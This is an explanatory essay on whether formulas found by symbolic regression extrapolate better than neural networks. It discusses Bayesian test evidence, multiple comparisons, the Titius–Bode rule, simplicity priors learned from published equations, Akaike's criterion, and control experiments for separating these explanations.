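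Garmaev's proxy fits this calculation. On a noise-free benchmark whose true formulas are short and within reach of the search, p might be 0.5 and f 0.01, so passing the test would raise the probability that a formula is right to 0.99. With noisy measurements and an unknown law, p would be lower and f higher.

Beating a network is weak evidence about f, because the network's error depends on its activation function and training, while f depends on how many wrong formulas would also have done well. To estimate f, a researcher can test the other formulas that fitted the training data about equally well on the same outside data and count how many pass. PySR already produces a list of such candidates. If most of them pass, the test has hardly distinguished between them, however badly the network did. The dark matter paper does not report the errors needed for this count.

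### Trying many formulas or many splits

The calculation assumes that one formula faced one test. If a researcher tests k wrong formulas, each with an independent chance f of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 0.01, the chance that at least one wrong formula passes is 18% for 20 formulas and 63% for 100. Suppose the chance that one of 20 formulas has the true form is 0.1. If the researcher tests all 20 and reports that one passed, the chance that the true form was among them rises only to about 0.37. One pass in 20 attempts at the strict test is therefore about as strong evidence as passing the moderate test on a single attempt. Formulas from a single search often resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together, so the effective number of attempts is usually smaller than k.

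How much good extrapolation supports a formula depends on how many formulas the researcher checked against data outside the training range. PySR may search a hundred million candidates inside that range, but if the researcher checks only the final choice against the outside data, that is still a single test. Points that helped to choose the formula, like the 40 that Sahoo and colleagues used, can't also provide an independent check on it.

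Choosing among splits of the data has the same effect. A researcher can hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs, or retrain the network from a different random start, and report only the comparison in which the formula beat the network. If a wrong formula had a 47% chance of beating the network on each of five independent splits, it would win at least once 96% of the time. Splits of one dataset overlap, so the actual chance would be lower. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the formula, the split and the pass mark before looking at the hidden data, and by reporting every comparison.

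### The Titius–Bode rule

Astronomers had a well-known success of this kind long before neural networks. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous from 1772. In astronomical units, the distance is

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. The rule needs an exception for Mercury, where the second term is dropped, and no known planet had n = 3.

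| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | – | 0.4 | 0.39 | Known to Titius |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | Known to Titius |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Known to Titius |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | Known to Titius |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | Known to Titius |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 | Known to Titius |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
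| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

The Titius-Bode rule's fit to the six known planets is weak evidence for it, since the rule has three adjustable constants, an exception and a gap. But Uranus was a real test outside the range of those planets. It lies about twice as far out as Saturn, and the rule was only 2% off. Twenty years after Uranus was discovered, astronomers found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly where the rule had left its gap.

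A careful astronomer applying Bayes' theorem would have come to believe the Titius–Bode rule. Suppose that wrong rules place the next planet at random between 1.4 and 3.4 times Saturn's distance from the Sun, the range of ratios between neighbouring planets then known. About 11% of such guesses fall within 5% of Uranus's distance. If the astronomer first gives the rule a probability of 0.1, the discovery of Uranus raises it to 0.49. A random guess between Mars and Jupiter has about an 8% chance of coming equally close to Ceres, so the discovery of Ceres raises the probability to 0.92.

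The calculation is wrong because it treats the serious rival rules as random guesses. The distances of neighbouring planets from the Sun differ by roughly similar ratios, and many simple rules reflect this. Doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.1 for Uranus, which is closer to the true value than the rule's 19.6. The geometric mean of the distances of Mars and Jupiter is 2.8, which is as accurate as the rule's value for Ceres. If half of the plausible wrong rules would have passed each test, the two successes would have raised the probability that the rule was right only from 0.1 to 0.29.

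For Neptune, the rule's value of 38.8 was 29% too large, and doubling the distance of Uranus gives nearly the same wrong answer. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who calculated Neptune's position from its pull on Uranus, both started from a distance close to the rule's.

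## Simplicity and the choice of functions as assumptions

Titius could not tell from the six planets he knew how far out his rule would hold. Data from a limited range never settle this kind of question, so a formula search has to rely on its simplicity prior and function library to answer it.

### Why data alone cannot settle an extrapolation

Suppose five inputs each have an output of 0 or 1, and the data cover three of them. The other two outputs can take four combinations. Any prediction gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so on average it gets one of the two right, as a coin toss would. David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. If the average gives every possible function equal weight, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs outside their training data.

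Formulas have the same problem. Take any formula f(x) that passes through measurements at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and add the term

c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ).

Adding c times a function that is zero only at the measured points gives a new formula that fits the data just as well. At any other point, a suitable c can give the new formula any value.

In practice nobody thinks all functions are equally likely, so some methods do better than others. But a method that extrapolates well must contain an assumption that suits the problem. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald argue that many learning methods are best understood as taking such an assumption as an input, alongside the data. One can then justify the method relative to that assumption. In symbolic regression, the assumption consists of the library of functions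 and the complexity weights.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

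Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date.

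A formula search can produce grue-like formulas, which switch from one expression to another at the edge of the data. The function library that Cranmer and colleagues used in 2020 had an if-then operation, which makes this possible. The search rejects such a formula only because the switch adds complexity without reducing the error.

### The price of a formula depends on the library

The library of functions also affects the length of formulas. Desmond points out that tan x has a shorter description than sin x / cos x only if the library includes the tangent. Under the description-length rule from the galaxy study, a formula's structure contributes k × ln n to its description length, where k is its number of symbols and n the number of different kinds. The formula tan x has two symbols of two kinds, which adds 1.4, while sin x / cos x has five symbols of four kinds, which adds 6.9. The difference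 of 5.5 makes tan x 256 times more probable before any data are considered, although the two formulas are the same function.

A preference for simpler formulas affects extrapolation when the candidate functions differ outside the range of the data. The polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24, which approximates cos x between −1 and 1, uses 13 symbols of four kinds and has a complexity score of 18.0, while cos x scores 1.4. The rule therefore initially favours the cosine by a factor of about 17 million. If the polynomial were the true law and the noise were 0.01, overcoming that preference would take roughly 22,000 measurements between −1 and 1, or a single measurement at x = 4.

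The preference would reverse if the library had no cosine but had a built-in function P(x) equal to this polynomial. Nobody would choose such a library, because cosines have turned up in many other problems and P has not. Counting symbols does not take this past experience into account.

### Priors learned from published formulas

Some researchers have explicitly built this experience into the search. *A Bayesian machine scientist* (Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program that learns its prior from existing formulas. According to *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023), these were 4,080 expressions from the Wikipedia pages of scientific equations named after people. The prior matches how often each operation appears in that collection, so a formula with many rare operations starts with a low probability. Without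 data, the program produces formulas that resemble the collection.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, concede that this choice of prior is in a sense arbitrary, but they value it for being explicit. They also argue that it matters less as data accumulate, because the prior contributes a fixed amount to a formula's score while the contribution of the data grows with the number of measurements. With enough data, the true formula scores best unless the prior gave it a probability of zero.

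That exception matters because leaving a function out of the library can amount to giving the true formula a probability of zero. The first equation learner had no division, so no amount of data would have led it to the cart-pendulum equations. Under the same argument, the data eventually favor the true formula, but the cosine example suggests how long that can take when all the data come from a narrow range.

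Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also describe a noise level above which no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many formulas have almost the same score but describe the data in incompatible ways, which they say is the norm in real datasets. They recommend averaging the predictions of many plausible formulas. In extrapolation, a wide spread among those predictions is a sign that the result depends heavily on which formula is chosen.

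Their method makes the best possible predictions on average if the prior matches the process that generated the formulas. In a benchmark, the researcher controls that process. Nobody knows the process behind the laws of nature, so the guarantee does not determine which prior to use for them.

Counting a formula's operations ignores how they are arranged. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, compare sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) with sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)). Both contain two sines and one addition, but sums of sines are common in physics and nested sines are rare. Bartlett and colleagues therefore adapted a simple language model, which predicts a word from the words before it, to give each operation a probability that depends on the operation it sits inside. They trained it on 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks and 41 from Wikipedia.

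Bartlett and colleagues tested the language model on noisy data from five known functions, alongside the plain description-length rule. The plain rule did better on √x, for which the language model often ranked the true formula only third. They suggest this happened because general powers were more common than square roots in its training equations. The language model did better on 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)), a curve that rises and levels off, as many quantities in science do. It found the true formula with fewer data points than the other methods needed.

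They then returned to the expansion of the universe. For 1,590 exploding stars, the plain rule had preferred

H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z),

where H is the expansion rate, z the redshift and θ a fitted constant. Desmond reports that this formula scored as 136 times more probable than the standard Friedmann equation, and that 36 formulas beat the Friedmann equation on these data. With the language model, expressions of the form xˣ disappeared from the top four, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth place. It was not among the training equations, but it is a sum of powers, like many of them.

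Some features of the learned prior also have no physical meaning. For example, it gives a higher probability to dividing by a constant than to multiplying by a constant, which makes no difference to the predictions. Bartlett and colleagues say that another collection of equations could reverse this. They also judged the new ranking better partly because it agreed with known physics, a check that is unavailable in a field where nobody knows the answer.

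### The case that simple formulas tend to be true

Physics gives the best argument for treating simplicity as a sign of truth. Newton's law of gravity was short, fitted rough data, and later proved far more accurate than those data, as Wigner stressed. If brevity had nothing to do with truth, a long run of such successes would be a strange coincidence. Sometimes a formula is short because the geometry behind it is simple. For example, an influence that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength falls as 1/r².

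But in that example, the geometry supports the exponent 2, and the formula's shortness adds little support. The record is also selective, because textbooks keep the short formulas that went on working and drop the others. Even the surviving formulas are not always the shortest that fit. General relativity adds terms to Newton's law, and the Friedmann equation is longer than the formulas that beat it.

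The expansion formula for the exploding stars extrapolates even worse than the earlier one, H² = θ(1 + z)². At the redshift of the cosmic microwave background, it makes H² larger than today's value by a factor with about 3,350 digits. The Friedmann equation, with matter as 30% of the total, gives a factor of about 400 million.

An even odder case comes from inflation, the brief burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists think occurred just after the Big Bang. Theories of inflation differ in a function V(φ), the energy of the field φ that drove it, and only three measured numbers constrain that function. Desmond describes an exhaustive search for V in which the winner was

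exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))).

The formula has six symbols and no fitted constants, and it fits the three numbers well. Desmond thinks it unlikely that a sensible theory of particle physics would lead to it. With so few data, almost any preference can make some formula rank first, so brevity alone is very weak evidence here.

Some true laws are short, so it makes sense to search short formulas first, but it does not follow that the shortest formula that fits is probably true.

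### Simplicity as past usefulness

In *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, slides for a 2025 talk, Cranmer rejects the usual account of simplicity and argues that people call a model simple when it uses tools that have already proved useful. Addition, for example, is an abstract invention that seems simple because it helps with so many problems. Models that now seem simple once seemed complex. He summarizes the truth behind Occam's razor as "useful models get reused".

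Tools that work in one field tend to work in others, and Cranmer suggests this is because all fields deal with the same universe and the same physics. He applies this idea to symbolic regression, which he says generalises best with operators common in the field. The dilogarithm, a function that appears in calculations of particle collisions, belongs in a library for particle physics but not for biology. The 2020 paper instead emphasised that simple symbolic models describe the universe remarkably well.

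Goodman proposed a related answer to his own puzzle. He argued that we may project "green" into the future because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, a property he called entrenchment. The learned priors are a numerical form of this idea, since they give higher probability to formulas that resemble earlier ones.

This view explains why researchers choose cosine over P(x), which counting symbols cannot do. Under this view, the evidence for a formula comes from the track record of its parts rather than from its length. If a formula contains an inverse square, the many inverse squares in physics count in its favour, and they are evidence beyond the data in hand.

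The view has two weaknesses. Past use reflects human habit as well as the world, and physicists may use powers and sines so often partly because they can do calculus with them. Past use also gives little guidance where the physics is new. A prior learned from Newtonian formulas would have counted against quantum mechanics, and physicists have no agreed record of success at the accelerations found in the outer parts of galaxies.

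The slides state the claim about operators without an experiment, but the inflation search comes close to one. Desmond replaced the count of symbols with a language model trained on a catalogue of published theories of inflation, and ran the search with two libraries, one with sines, square roots, squares and cubes, and the other with a general power. The top-ranked formulas were θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with the first and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with the second. Both look more like physics than the tower of exponentials, but they are different formulas, and nobody knows which would predict a new measurement better. A more informative test would train such a model only on equations published before some date and check whether it then favours laws that scientists found later.

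### Simplicity as protection against overfitting

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made a more modest claim for simplicity in a 1994 paper, *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable constants always fits the existing data at least as well, but part of the better fit comes from matching noise. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, one can estimate how well the model will predict new data by

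log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable constants.

The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are if the model is right. A constant is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least one unit. This argument does not depend on the world being simple. A false model with few constants can predict better than a true one with many, because the data may not determine the many constants accurately.

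Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, for example, generated data from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x with varying amounts of noise. When the noise was large, their program sometimes chose a formula simpler than the line. They defend the choice because the simpler formula's extra error was tiny compared with the noise. That defense holds for new data in the same range of x, but outside that range the extra error can become serious. If the simpler formula were a constant, its error would grow by 4.1 for every further unit of x, however noisy the original data were.

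PySR, run with its default settings, overfitted the noisy data. When the data had no pattern, just scatter around the constant 31, it chose something much more complex than a constant in all 12 combinations of sample size and noise. Under its selection rule, PySR can never choose a constant, because there is no simpler candidate for a constant to improve on. A researcher who relies on this rule will therefore get a more complex formula even when the data have no pattern. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo developed the program that did better, but this flaw follows from PySR's rule and doesn't depend on their comparison.

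Another calculation separates the benefit of a short list from that of short formulas. Suppose a researcher writes down 22 million formulas with fixed constants, about as many as Desmond and colleagues tried on the galaxies. Call a formula bad if it misses at least one in ten measurements from a given range. The chance that a bad formula fits all of 300 independent measurements from that range is at most 0.9³⁰⁰, so the chance that any bad formula on the list does so is below one in two million. This bound depends on the number of formulas and not on their length, so it would also hold for 22 million long ones, provided that the researcher chose them before seeing the data. It does not cover measurements outside the range.

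Later philosophical work has mostly refined this position. Sober's *Ockham's Razors* (2015) argues that parsimony has no single justification and that its relevance depends on assumptions about the subject. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) finds a sound argument for simple classes of hypotheses, since a method that chooses from a simple class comes with a better guarantee. But the guarantee is only that the method will do nearly as well as the best member of the class, and judging whether the class has a good member takes prior knowledge.

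Overfitting probably explains part of the results in several of the comparisons with networks, but it cannot explain why a formula stays accurate far outside its training range. Neither cos x nor its polynomial approximation has an adjustable constant, so Akaike's penalty is the same for both.

### Networks with suitable inputs and structure

If formulas extrapolate because of the function library, networks should extrapolate too once someone builds the right functions into them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), by Keyulu Xu and colleagues, was an early systematic study of extrapolation in networks. Its main theorem, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues summarise it in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), is that ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. These networks therefore fail to extrapolate most curved targets, but they can learn linear ones if the training data are varied enough.

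This suggests doing the nonlinear part of the calculation before the network sees the data. Xu's group tried this for bodies that attract each other by gravity, giving a graph network an extra input for each pair of bodies: the mass times the displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. The input contained no new information, but the network now only had to add up these terms, which is a linear task. It then extrapolated much better to unfamiliar masses and distances.

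The equation learner, itself a network, had already done the same on the pendulum. So the advantage does not belong to formulas as such.

Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training data only when its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They say a person supplied that structure in every successful network they consider. Their rule for finding where a network will fail is that an output inherits the limits of every fitted part used to calculate it. For the dark matter network, this rule points to the last step, where a fitted network had to turn unusually large totals into densities.

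Their claim is too strong if "generalises" means predicting well enough to pass a test. The wrong formula for F-2 was accurate out to twice its training range, and other wrong formulas have beaten networks by large margins. The claim is more plausible if it means staying accurate at any distance. Rocha and colleagues add that only a model restricted to an exact class of hypotheses can show which distant predictions the data determine. But that depends on the class being right, since a search without division could be equally certain about its predictions for the cart-pendulum and still be wrong.

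### When the library lacks part of the law

In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the formula search has an incomplete library. The search built an equation as a weighted sum of functions from the library. The test used a simulated damped pendulum with three extra forces, proportional to cos 3θ, exp(−θ²) and tanh of the angular velocity, where θ is the pendulum's angle. The library had sines, cosines and low powers, but none of these three functions.

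They compared it with two neural models and two hybrids, in which a network models whatever the formula misses. OrthoReg, their own hybrid, penalises the network for reproducing anything the library could express. The table gives errors in the predicted rates of change as a fraction of the signal's mean square, so a model that always predicts zero would score 1.

| Model | Error on data like the training data | Error on the hardest outside test |
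|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 0.013 | 3,400 |
| Formula plus network, standard penalty | 0.014 | 790 |
| Physics-informed neural network | 0.016 | 94 |
| Universal differential equation | 0.016 | 102 |
| OrthoReg | 0.019 | 2 |

The formula search fitted the familiar data best but extrapolated worst, with an error more than 30 times that of the neural models. It used about 11 terms on average, while OrthoReg used fewer than four, probably because the search combined available functions to imitate the missing ones. Those combinations fit only where there are data. Richter and Kilbertus note that a standard version of the search, which removes small terms outright, identifies the right terms better but gives unstable long predictions.

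OrthoReg's error is far lower, but on this scale still about twice that of always predicting zero. On another extrapolation test, of the pendulum's motion, every model scored about 1. The experiment shows that a formula's advantage over a network can reverse when the library lacks part of the law, but not that hybrids solve extrapolation.

### Training the network to be simpler

Researchers can also give a network a preference for simplicity before distillation. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) argue in *Teaching the Teacher* that ordinary networks learn irregular functions that a short formula cannot match. They therefore added a penalty on how sharply the network's output changes with its inputs, and then distilled a formula from the smoother network.

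Across 20 datasets with 50 runs each, formulas from the smoother networks explained more of the variation in test data. The average gain in R² was 0.053 with a penalty applied at the training points and 0.036 with one that limits the network's slope everywhere. Three datasets account for more than half of the total gain. On data from a power plant, R² rose only from 0.909 to 0.911.

The smoother networks were less accurate. On Californian house prices, the ordinary network had an R² of 0.77 and a moderately smoothed one 0.56, while a formula search without a network reached 0.43. So a less accurate network can produce a better formula, because the formula can match it more closely. Dhar and colleagues did not test anything outside the training range. If a smoothed network extrapolated as well as the formula distilled from it, smoothness would explain the formula's advantage over an ordinary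 network, and the formula's form would matter less.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The dark matter formula is a good subject for such controls because its true form is unknown. Its cutoff comes from a distance raised to a power of about 20. One control is to remove both powers and logarithms from the library, since the search could rebuild powers from an exponential and a logarithm. The search might then describe the cutoff with an exponential instead. If the new formula predicted the densest halos equally well, the data would support a cutoff and a sum over neighbours, but not that particular power.

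To test a formula by swapping function libraries, the researcher has to remove the functions that the formula uses. In the inflation search, the tower of exponentials ranked first with both libraries when the score counted symbols, but this is poor evidence for it because both libraries contained the exponential. The researcher should also compare predictions outside the data, and change the complexity weights or the prior, as Werner and colleagues did with the parabola and the cosine.

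To test Cranmer's view, a researcher could compare two libraries of the same size, one with functions common in the field and one with functions rare there. The formulas from both would need to be similar in length and fit the training data about equally well. If the formulas built from common functions still extrapolated better across many problems, the functions' past usefulness would explain a difference in extrapolation that formula length does not.

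Another control is to give the network the same assumptions as the formula. For the halos, this could mean supplying the total mass within the cutoff as an input and making the last step linear. The network's weights should also be chosen on random held-out halos, so that overfitting doesn't put it at a disadvantage. If the network then did as well as the formula on dense halos, the formula's advantage would have come from its structure, which the network can share. That structure could still be true, since a network with Newton's law built in extrapolates well because the law is right. The control tests whether writing the model as a short formula adds anything.

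The remaining control is to count how many rival formulas pass the same test outside the training range, as the Bayes calculation requires. The rivals should match the formula in length, number of constants and error inside that range, so that simplicity can't explain a difference between them. Some should use other function libraries.
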